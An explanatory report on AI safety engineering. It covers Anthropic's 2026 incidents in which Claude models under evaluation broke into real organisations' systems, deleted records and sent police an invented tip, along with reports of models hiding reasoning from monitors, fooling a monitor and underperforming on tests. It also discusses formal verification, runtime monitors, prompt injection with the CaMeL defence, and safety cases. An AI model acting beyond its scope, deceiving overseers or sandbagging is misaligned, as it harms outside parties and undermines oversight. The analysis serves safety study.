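Internal models may also be the most capable ones. In November 2026, Business Standard relayed an Axios report that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about unreleased models far more capable than the public ones. Some of these models had reportedly shown signs of concealing their reasoning from the people monitoring them. The report relies on unnamed sources, and outsiders can't check it by testing the models. While a model stays internal, its developer also can't rely on customers and independent researchers to find faults it missed.

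## A test environment wrongly believed to be offline

Before Anthropic releases its models, it tests how well they can hack, partly to decide which safeguards they need. In the first half of 2026 it ran many of these tests with the usual safeguards switched off, because it believed the test environments had no connection to the internet. Some of the environments were connected, and Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations.

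The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Irregular, an outside company that builds and helps run such tests, supplied the environments. Anthropic told the model in its instructions that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which noticed it until late July. Both thought a capability restriction kept the model offline, but the model had only been told, falsely, that it had no access.

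### What the searches found

Anthropic began reviewing its old tests on 23 July and halted all security tests the same day. It searched 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had gained unauthorised access to an organisation's systems. Four of the six involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents at three organisations, the earliest in April. The two organisations it had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

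Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which spot checks can easily miss. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests were over. If a reviewer looks at a random fraction f of the runs and recognises every breach he sees, his chance of catching at least one of the six is

1 − (1 − f)^6

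This gives a 6 per cent chance if he samples one run in 100, and 47 per cent if he samples one in ten. For a 95 per cent chance, he would have to review about 39 per cent of the runs, or roughly 55,000.

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set of tests with internet access that its July search had missed. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, describes all four incidents.

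| Model | Runs | What happened outside the test | Found in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | August |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Downloaded user data from a real company and deleted records | July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Harmful software ran on 15 outside systems, and the model entered a security company's database | July |
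| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into unrelated systems, then stopped | July |

The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious, which is some evidence that the method works. However, the first stage filtered out 98 per cent of the transcripts, so a breach that left no obvious sign of internet access would never have reached the second stage.

### How one assumption disabled several protections

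Switching off the safeguards to measure a model's full ability was reasonable as long as the test environment was truly isolated, because attacking a fictional company there hurts nobody. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in these incidents. But it had left them off during testing because it was relying on the isolation, so both protections were missing.

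Suppose every run includes one attempt on an outside system, the isolation is missing in one run in 1,000, and the safeguards miss one attempt in 100. If both protections are in use and fail independently, one run in 100,000 causes harm. If the developer switches off the safeguards, trusting the isolation, one run in 1,000 does.

The belief that the test was offline also weakened other protections. A test with only fictional targets looked low-risk, so it seemed to need little monitoring. The instructions did not specify where the models could look for the flag, which would hardly have mattered if there had been nothing real to find. The models still had their safety training, but Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, which gave them a reason to treat a real company as part of the exercise. In the Opus 4.7 tests, the fictional target also shared its name with a real website.

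A mistaken assumption can also cause software that reviews the test afterwards to miss an incident. Anthropic later tested new monitors on the transcripts of the three July incidents. The monitors check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs of sabotage and recklessness. Anthropic found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

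### Checks before a test begins

Trying to load an outside web page from every machine the model could use could have exposed the error before the tests. The check would have needed to include the fictional targets as well as the machine where the model starts, because the open connection was on machines that the models reached during the exercise. The runs in the four incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a connection test would have added little to the time or cost. Anthropic lists validating all internet access paths among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

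A successful check shows only that no connection was open at that moment. An engineer who changes the environment the next day can open one by accident, so the check has to come before every evaluation. A successful check also doesn't show whether a barrier will hold against a capable model. OpenAI had built isolation and was enforcing it, but it failed in July 2026, and the disclosure of that failure prompted Anthropic's review.

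Testers should also check that the model can complete the task. In the research model's run, the environment shut down the target after 24 hours, as configured, and the model looked for the flag elsewhere. Anthropic later replayed parts of this run with an added instruction that the model could end a broken task without penalty. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. Adding such an instruction takes almost no effort, and the early version of Opus 4.6 might also have stopped if it had been given one.

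### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which would be a fault in the models' own behaviour. The models had been doing what the test asked, based on false information, and Anthropic found no sign that any of them was pursuing a goal of its own. The company was also somewhat reassured that the research model, its newest, had stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

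By 31 August Anthropic was describing two faults in the models as well as the security failure. The September report develops this view and calls the faults biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively to justify continuing, and recklessness means pressing on with a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements.

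In one test, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the computer output that the original had seen, one item at a time. The copies judged 79 per cent of the items to come from real systems. During the incident, the original had clearly labelled new evidence as real in only three cases, about 1 per cent of its actions. This comparison probably exaggerates the original's bias, because Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each item was real, whereas the original was busy with a task and had been told that it was offline. Even an impartial reader would discount some evidence after being told that.

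Anthropic's replays are more persuasive. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript after editing what it had just seen. When they added stronger evidence that the internet was real just before the model committed to its most harmful plan, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent. It still went ahead with the plan about 45 per cent of the time, much as before. If the model had made an honest mistake, better evidence should have made it go ahead less often.

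When a line of text stated outright that the system was on the public internet, Mythos 5 abandoned its original route in every replay, although in 22 per cent of cases it then looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan. A high probability that the system was on the public internet was not enough to stop the model. A careful security tester would stop and ask if they thought there was even a one-in-ten chance that a target belonged to a stranger.

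The replays also made the July account less reassuring. When restarted from the point where it had recognised a real company, the research model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been lucky. Anthropic notes that the model might still have stopped eventually if each decision were fairly independent of the last, but it doesn't know whether they were.

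Opus 4.7 fits the first explanation better. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target because it was reachable and had the right name. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its behaviour still counts as reckless, since it almost never questioned its assumption, but clearer instructions might have prevented the harm.

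Anthropic also searched the models' internal activations for signs of doubt that the models had not expressed. It found a few in Mythos 5 but treats them as weak evidence, because the tools it used can produce false explanations.

An incident at AISI also suggests that bad information was not the whole problem. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a security test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. As with the agents that exceeded an instructed scope, a working connection was enough for this to happen.

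Anthropic still believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The faults in the models explain why little else prevented harm once the isolation was missing. Both explanations come from Anthropic, whose models and procedures were at fault, and outsiders can check only part of the evidence, such as the Mythos 5 transcript that it published. The company has also signed an agreement giving METR access to transcripts and employees for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

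### The new rules for testing

In August, Anthropic replaced trust in the set-up with several separate protections. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to block internet access by default, except for the connection to the model, and to verify this before each evaluation. Testers should also confirm that the task is solvable and have the model look for weaknesses in the environment under close human supervision. During the test, a monitor given the permitted scope should alert a person and end the run if the model goes outside that scope.

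Anthropic applies the same rules to its own tests. It has also added a classifier that looks for attempts to leave an environment or unexpected internet access and blocks the action before it takes effect. When Anthropic checked recent internal tests, it found several more configuration errors that models had made use of, though none had led to the compromise of an outside system. Such errors appear common enough that developers should expect them.

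Under one rule, Anthropic now wants prompts to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new sentence still applies if the isolation fails, whereas the old one becomes false and misleads the model when its judgement matters most.

An instruction is still only a scope limit, and Anthropic's experiments show that it can quickly become less effective. In replays of the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder to keep to the named targets stopped the model 90 per cent of the time if it came immediately before the model's next action, but only 40 per cent of the time if the model had taken three more turns since. An instruction at the start might work better, because the model would read it before choosing a plan. But these runs lasted hundreds of actions, so a developer would have to test whether the model still followed the instruction at the end.

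Newer models behave better but are still not dependable. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result is an uncertain guide to what they would do on the real internet.

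Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, reports cases outside security testing in which Claude misused a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website or got round restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal and the cases were much less serious than the earlier incidents.

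On 18 July, one model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September. The instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

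Anthropic responded by extending its restrictions on live internet access to all internal evaluations. The restrictions will remain until the company can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. In the company's tests, its detection and blocking tools stopped all of the reported cases, but it already knew about those cases. Keeping access closed in the meantime protects outsiders from cases the company doesn't know about.

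The restriction makes some tests less realistic, since many customers use Claude online and an offline test cannot show everything a model will do there. Anthropic has dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. Each evaluation it moves offline needs the connection test that would have exposed the error in Irregular's environments.

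## Limits proved in advance or enforced by separate software

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had verified the isolation their tests relied on. Engineers who need a stronger limit can try to prove mathematically, before anyone uses a system, that it will never produce a forbidden output. They can also leave the system unchanged and have separate software check each action and block or override the unsafe ones. Aviation researchers have tried both, and since 2025 security researchers have built similar checks around language-model agents.

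### Small networks for avoiding collisions

Large commercial aircraft carry a system that warns pilots of an impending collision. Researchers have been developing a successor, and ACAS Xu is its version for unmanned aircraft. It advises the aircraft to turn left or right, or reports that there is no conflict. Its developers first stored this advice in a table that matched sensor readings to the best action. The table took up more than two gigabytes, a lot for the certified computers on an aircraft, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace it. Together these need less than three megabytes.

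Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five pieces of advice, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system gives the one with the lowest score. The previous advice and the time left before the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks is used.

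Developers had tested collision-avoidance software in 1.5 million simulated encounters before *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argued that no number of simulations can prove a network free of faults. A network gives an answer for every possible distance, including the infinitely many between any two that engineers have tested. The paper offered a method that can check a whole range of inputs at once.

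### How Reluplex searches for a forbidden output

The networks consist of connected nodes. Each node multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds them up. It passes on the total if this is positive, and zero otherwise:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

Reluplex searches a given range of inputs for one that produces a forbidden output. If it proves that none exists, the limit holds throughout the range.

A toy network has one input, x, between −1 and 2. One node computes max(0, x), another computes max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. Outputs above 2 are forbidden. When a node is on, the first outputs x and the second outputs −x. When off, either outputs zero. Each node can be on or off, so there are four cases.

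| First node | Second node | Inputs in this case | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | x from 0 to 2 | x, so at most 2 |
| Off | On | x from −1 to 0 | −x, so at most 1 |
| On | On | Only x = 0 | 0 |
| Off | Off | Only x = 0 | 0 |

No case gives an output above 2, so the limit holds for every x in the range. The proof works because, within each case, the network only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants, and mathematicians have long had efficient methods for such problems.

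An ACAS Xu network has 300 of these nodes in six layers, and therefore 2^300 combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10^90. Reluplex avoids checking most of them. It starts by letting nodes break the ReLU rule, then repairs the violations one at a time. It considers "on" and "off" separately for a node only after repairing that node several times. Meanwhile, it narrows the range of values each node can take. If a node's total can't be negative, for example, the node must be on, so Reluplex doesn't need to consider the alternative. Katz and colleagues found that considering both cases for about a tenth of the nodes often settled all the others.

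### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on a single network and others on dozens. Six held on every network they tried. Reluplex proved, for instance, that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in specified situations with an intruder directly ahead. It also proved, after more than five hours, that one network always advises a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left.

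Reluplex proved for 41 networks that "clear of conflict" gets a good score when the intruder is distant and much slower, but it ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time checking whether one network ever advises a strong turn when the aircraft are far apart in altitude.

The network violated one property in a way that needed fixing. If the aircraft are far apart in height and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network should either continue that advice or declare the aircraft clear of conflict, but Reluplex found an input for which it did neither. The network's output differed from the original table, as simulations had already suggested, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

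Another property failed on 35 networks, which sometimes gave "clear of conflict" the worst score even though the intruder was distant and slower. The researchers judged this acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so the written rule was stricter than safety required. A rule can also be too lenient, in which case a proof can succeed even though the system is dangerous.

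Each of the ten properties concerns a single piece of advice, but in flight, each turn changes the readings that the next network receives. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) examined the networks together with the aircraft's movement and found the early prototype unsafe. The individual proofs were still valid, but they did not cover a whole encounter.

### How far proofs scale

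Researchers compare their verification software in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists test problems that range from ACAS Xu networks, with about 13,000 parameters each, to an image classifier with 138 million. For the classifier, the software has to determine whether changing certain pixels of a given picture could change the network's answer. A proof that it couldn't would not cover other pictures or show that the original answer was right.

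Language models are transformers, which are harder to verify than simpler networks. The competition's two image-recognition transformers have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and they classify about 60 per cent of unaltered test images correctly. A language model with 70 billion parameters is around 500 times larger than the competition's biggest network of any type. Someone would also have to express "never gives dangerous medical advice" as a condition on numbers before software could prove that a model meets it.

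Verification software can be wrong. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition awards ten points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, because a false proof of safety is worse than no answer. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural-network verification an open problem.

### A simple controller that takes over

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends checking systems while they run, particularly where complete verification is still infeasible. Engineers call this runtime assurance. In the usual design, a complex controller operates the system until a monitor detects that it is approaching the edge of a safe region. The monitor then switches control to a simple backup that engineers have verified. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the complex controller may be a neural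 network or even a human pilot.

Suppose a neural network flies a delivery drone that must stay within a certain area. The drone is heading for the boundary at its top speed of 20 metres a second. Its backup controller does nothing except brake. If the switch takes half a second and the drone slows by four metres per second squared, it needs

20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 4) = 10 + 50 = 60 metres

to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch controllers at least 60 metres from the boundary. Nobody needs to know why the neural network flew that way, because the calculation holds whatever the network was trying to do. But it does depend on the brakes. If a tailwind halves the braking, the drone needs 110 metres and stops 50 metres outside its area.

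Engineers normally verify the backup controller in advance, which rules out many controllers that work well in practice. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) proved that checks during operation can replace this step. In a case study on groups of F-16 aircraft, the checks provably prevented collisions even though the neural networks flying the aircraft occasionally gave unsafe commands.

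A drone's boundary is easy to enforce because ordinary navigation equipment can measure the drone's position, much as Waymo can check whether a car is inside its service area. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains why guarding against collisions on a road is harder. The guard has to detect people and vehicles, which usually takes machine learning, and its checks on the car's actions are useless if that detection is wrong.

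In 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking with a bicycle. Over more than four seconds, the car classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and something unknown. Because the classification kept changing, the software never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same classifications could not have helped. A simple emergency brake with its own sensors is easier to assure, but it mainly prevents collisions with whatever is in front of the car.

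Nuclear power stations combine crude and sophisticated protection. One system runs the plant, another corrects it when it nears its limits, and a highly assured system shuts it down if both fail. The safety guarantee depends on the shutdown system, but the correcting system makes expensive shutdowns rare. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar arrangement for self-driving cars, in which a second AI system intervenes early and gently so that the emergency brake is seldom needed.

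### Permissions outside a language model

An assistant that reads email may obey text in a message, such as "forward all messages to this address", as if its user had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Developers can train models to resist it, but Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that even blocking 99 per cent of attacks is a failure, because an attacker looks for the remaining 1 per cent.

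CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, limits what a successful prompt injection can do. It builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023 and divides the work between two language models. One model, the planner, writes a short program to carry out the user's request without access to the contents of emails or documents. The other, the reader, extracts information from them but can't use tools.

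Ordinary software then runs the program. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that this software labels each piece of data with its source and the people who may read it. Before a tool runs, the software checks the labels against the rules and allows or refuses the action. This applies least privilege, an old security principle that each part of a system should have only the permissions it needs. The reader, for example, doesn't need to send email, so it has no way to.

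Suppose Maya's assistant is allowed to email only people on a meeting's invitation. She asks it to send Friday's agenda to the person named as chair in the meeting notes. The planner writes a program that opens the invitation and the notes, uses the reader to find the chair's address, and sends the agenda there.

An attacker has added a line to the notes giving an outside email address for the chair. The model that reads the notes returns that address as the chair's. CaMeL's software records that the address came from the notes, which are not a trusted source, and compares it with the invitation before sending anything. The address isn't on the invitation, so the software blocks the email or asks Maya to approve it.

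A planted instruction to forward Maya's entire inbox would fail for a different reason. The planner never reads the notes, so its program contains no step for forwarding the inbox.

The attacker could still give the address of Tom, who is on the invitation but isn't the chair. The rule would let Tom receive the agenda, which may contain something he shouldn't see. Maya could add a rule about who may read each document, but somebody has to write and maintain all these rules. Willison also worries that users who are asked for approval too often will start saying yes to everything.

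### CaMeL's results and later work

Researchers often test such defences on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which attackers have planted instructions in the material an agent reads. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) extended it to groups of agents that work together. Attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent of the time when CaMeL protected each agent.

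*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, tested CaMeL on the single-agent version. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks without an attack, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The test used an adapted version of CaMeL and came from a competitor, so it may understate CaMeL's usefulness. However, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on CaMeL's rule checks halved its performance on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

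Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by researchers at IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere that recommends deliberately making agents less useful by preventing them from solving arbitrary tasks. A business with a few well-defined tasks can accept this limit more easily than a person who wants an assistant for everything.

After 629 failed attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.5 per cent by the rule of three, and a determined attacker may try something the testers did not. The better reason to trust CaMeL is that an injection can't add steps to the planner's program. But Garby and colleagues point out that there is no mathematical proof that CaMeL's protection works as intended, and they found gaps in how it tracks data.

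They built an alternative in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The proofs apply to the software that calls the language model, so they don't depend on how the model behaves. In tests on the banking tasks, 2 of 1,296 attacks still succeeded, so a theorem about how information flows through a program doesn't guarantee that every attack will fail.

CaMeL checks a rule only when a tool is about to run. Nikolaou and colleagues added software that examines the whole plan first. It works out the orders in which the steps could happen and searches for one that breaks a rule, much as Reluplex searches for a forbidden output. Suppose a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from its network. If the plan contains no approval step, the software rejects it and shows the planner the error to correct. The check is cautious, so it may also reject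 some safe plans.

A group of agents can be vulnerable even if each agent is protected individually. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that one agent can pass untrusted information to another, which then treats it as a trusted request. Sending instructions and data separately reduced successful attacks to 0.0 per cent in their test. It also reduced the number of tasks the agents completed, but the reduction was smaller for more capable models. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that the protection of data is only probabilistic for agents that operate a computer through its screen.

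### What the guarantees assume

Each of these guarantees protects against a harm only if the rule covers that harm. The rule about meeting invitations prevents Maya's assistant from emailing strangers, but not from sending a confidential agenda to Tom. The ACAS Xu proofs ruled out certain bad advice, but not a dangerous sequence of turns.

Every relevant action also has to pass through the check. Suppose Maya's assistant can edit invitations as well as send email, and no rule covers editing. She asks it to invite everyone named in the notes, where an attacker has added his own address. The assistant adds him to the invitation and is then allowed to email him. A developer therefore has to find every tool that can send information out or change the facts a rule depends on. The open connection in Anthropic's tests was a similar oversight.

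Finally, the equipment and software have to behave as the proof assumes. The drone's monitor needs correct data on the drone's position and braking ability. Reluplex rounds numbers to save time, and Katz and colleagues concede that their safeguards against rounding errors don't guarantee a correct result. CaMeL's rules offer little protection if an attacker can change them or the software that applies them.

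These assumptions are still easier to examine than the behaviour of a large neural network. An engineer can measure a drone's braking in a strong wind, and a security tester can list an assistant's tools, but neither could list every input that might cause a language model to violate an instruction.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending such proofs to much more powerful systems. Its approach combines a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification according to the model. For the drone, the model would describe its movement and the wind, and the specification would require it to stay inside its area.

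Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in a dangerous system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before releasing it, but users got around its safeguards within a day. Testers may also miss a fault that somebody has deliberately hidden, or a system may recognise the test and behave differently. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI today to early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better engineering knowledge later cut the rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade.

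A guarantee could be a proof that the system always meets the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Either would be much more informative than a statement that testers found no serious problems.

The proposal's most demanding requirement is a model of the world that covers every future effect relevant to the specification. This is manageable for a drone that must not cross a boundary, but for an assistant that writes a letter to a grieving relative, the model would have to predict how the relative will react. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" and "causation" are hard to define formally.

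Bloomfield and Rushby's experience with conventional systems supports this objection. They write in their 2024 report that identifying the right assumptions about a system's surroundings is often the hardest and most error-prone part of engineering. A proof built on a mistaken assumption could lead people to trust a dangerous system more than they would have without the proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several models and specifications, and overestimating possible effects where the models are uncertain. This would make mistakes less dangerous, but a sufficiently cautious model may rule out most useful actions. CaMeL's rules have the same problem on a smaller scale. The approach is promising for machines with clear physical limits, but for general assistants, nobody has yet specified harm precisely enough to prove much about it.

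### Safe use of AI

*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) argues that developers should aim for the "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". Bloomfield and Rushby think that aligning an opaque model, so that its goals reliably match people's, is an intractable problem. They want engineers to treat the model as an untrusted component, identify the harms that could arise in a particular application, and build checks around the model. They want regulators to assess the finished system in its setting and require protections such as external monitoring and a safe way to fail.

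Their 2024 report explains why understanding a system matters as well as testing it. Some aviation requirements allow no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight, which would take around 115,000 years to demonstrate by testing alone. If a system has run for n hours without a failure and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without one is only about even. But if engineers were already 95 per cent confident that the system contained no relevant faults, it is likely to run for another 10n hours without a failure after the same test. Engineers can understand a simple guard well enough to have that confidence before testing it, but they seldom understand the neural network it guards that well.

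Enforcing limits with separate software works best when a simple program can recognise a bad result. Finding a good rota for a hospital may take AI, but ordinary software can easily check that no nurse works two shifts at once. If the pharmacy connected its chatbot to the order tool, the ordering software could refuse any order for a prescription drug without a valid prescription, even if the chatbot had accepted it. Checking the chatbot's advice on sleeping pills is much harder, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such checks will probably need more AI. In that case, the checker should differ from the model it monitors and be shown to be more reliable.

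Bloomfield and Rushby disagree with Dalrymple's group more about the dangers ahead than about engineering. In October 2025, the two considered threats from superintelligent AI remote and wanted attention to go to systems only slightly more capable than those of the time. They already listed help with computer attacks among the hazards. Since then, agents have broken into real organisations during tests. This supports their call for external checks, but the agents' hacking ability also makes such checks harder to build. Unlike a drone's neural network, an agent that is good at hacking might look for faults in the software that enforces its limits, which therefore has to run where the agent can't reach or change it.

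## Safety cases that claim a model is incapable of harm

A developer who can show that a model couldn't carry out or help with a cyberattack doesn't need software to stop it from doing so. Such an inability argument doesn't depend on filters, isolation or the good intentions of users. Under the strict standard set out in *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), the system must be unable to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even when run on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power.

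Clymer and colleagues explain this by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond. An infant who can't walk won't steal even an unguarded diamond, which corresponds to inability. A robber in jail won't steal it either, but only while he is locked up. They call this a control argument, and it fits the pharmacy's missing order tool, which a developer could connect at any time. Removing hazardous knowledge comes closer to inability, but only until someone trains the knowledge back in.

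"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems," published in March 2024, said that AI systems at the time seemed "utterly incapable" of causing a catastrophe. It predicted that developers would need other arguments as systems improved, because an AI that could do half of all economically valuable thinking would probably have some dangerous abilities too.

### From an attack on infrastructure to a test score

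*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model is incapable of causing harm through cyberattacks. It starts with a harm and narrows it down to something a test can measure.

The developer first describes who might attack what, and how. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit security flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as a power grid. The developer has to show that the model doesn't make this person as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice, who is more skilled. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the easiest attacks, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

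The attacker would need help finding a flaw and exploiting it. Nobody can safely test this on a real power grid, so the developer uses capture-the-flag exercises as proxies. In one exercise, the model might have to identify which file in a program contains a flaw and which lines of code are responsible.

To interpret the scores, the developer needs to know how well people do without the model. Suppose non-experts with only a search engine solve 10 per cent of the exercises and apprentices solve 40 per cent. If non-experts using the model solve 15 per cent, still far below the apprentices, the developer concludes that the model provides no serious "uplift" for this attack. After doing the same for other attacks, the developer claims that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

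This claim could hold even if the model did considerable harm. A score of 39 per cent would still be below the apprentices' level, but non-experts would succeed almost four times as often as before. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that later work should cover more frequent attacks and more skilful ones.

They also define "unacceptable" without a number, because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test scores to a probability of harm. Clymer and colleagues do suggest a possible limit, a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe during the period of use, but a developer would still have to show from test scores that the risk is within it. Until someone can do that, the template produces a reasoned judgement about risk, not a safety guarantee.

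No test can cover kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on the developer to watch for new attacks and take the model offline if necessary. Goemans and colleagues warn that an attack may do damage before anyone reacts, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

### Whether the tests represent the attack

A model can fail a proxy test for reasons that have little to do with the harm being tested for. AISI's simulated network Cooling Tower tests attacks on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model could not complete Cooling Tower in April 2026, but got stuck in the network's ordinary IT systems. The failure was therefore weak evidence about its ability to attack physical equipment. By May, a newer version of the model had completed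 Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

Starting with the easiest attacks makes sense only if models and people find the same things difficult. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* points out that models struggle with some tasks that people can do quickly and easily complete some that people find difficult. A model could fail a beginner's exercise and still be useful for part of an expert's attack.

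Goemans and colleagues describe other ways the choice of tests can go wrong. Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so a developer may not know what to test. A company that wants to release its model has an incentive to pick exercises the model does badly on. Testing a model separately on finding flaws and exploiting them may not show what it can do when it combines the two. Independent experts can check whether the exercises were a fair choice, but they can't help with secret methods unless they have access to government knowledge.

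### How hard the testers tried

A failed test is evidence of inability only if the testers seriously tried to get the model to succeed. This effort is called elicitation. Testers can improve the instructions, give the model tools such as a web browser, connect it to software that helps it work through many steps, and fine-tune it on examples of people solving similar tasks. Goemans and colleagues want testers to continue until further work brings little improvement, at least when the possible attackers are sophisticated.

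Clymer and colleagues consider fine-tuning on human solutions the best available check for hidden ability. If a model still fails after training on good solutions, it probably can't do the task by the method they show. But it might succeed by a different method, or the testers might have used too few examples. A hostile state may also have better examples than the testers, such as a private database of security flaws.

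A limited computing budget can also make a model look less capable than it is. In one set of tests, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare them over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not reliably solve one of the six longest tasks under this cap, but solved it on every attempt when AISI removed the cap. In tests on simulated networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit.

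The number of attempts matters too. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of failing ten tests in a row (0.95^10), but an attacker who keeps trying will probably succeed eventually. Ten failures in ten tests are consistent with a true success rate as high as 26 per cent, since a model with that rate would still fail all ten about 5 per cent of the time (0.74^10).

Models may also underperform when they recognise a test, in which case their failure is not good evidence that they lack the ability.

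### How much margin the claim needs

Even a thorough test covers only the tools and training methods that existed at the time. Clymer and colleagues therefore ask developers to show a margin of safety, meaning that the model is far from having the dangerous ability. Testers can measure this margin with easier versions of a task. A model that can't exploit a flaw even when shown the faulty line of code has a larger margin than one that fails only because it can't find the line.

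The margin has to cover better software around the model, larger computing budgets and later fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler cited research showing that such improvements after training can make a large difference. An open-weight model needs a particularly large margin, since the developer can't withdraw it.

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in the argument as simply true or false, and suggest that later safety cases assign probabilities. Suppose a developer is 90 per cent confident of each of five claims: that it chose the right attacks, exercises and threshold, that its testers tried hard enough, and that the margin is large enough. If the claims are independent, the confidence that all five are true is only

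0.9^5 ≈ 0.59, or 59 per cent

The developer would need about 99 per cent confidence in each claim to be 95 per cent confident in the whole argument. The model might still be safe if one claim were false, but the argument would no longer be a good reason to think so.

### Cyber ability during 2026

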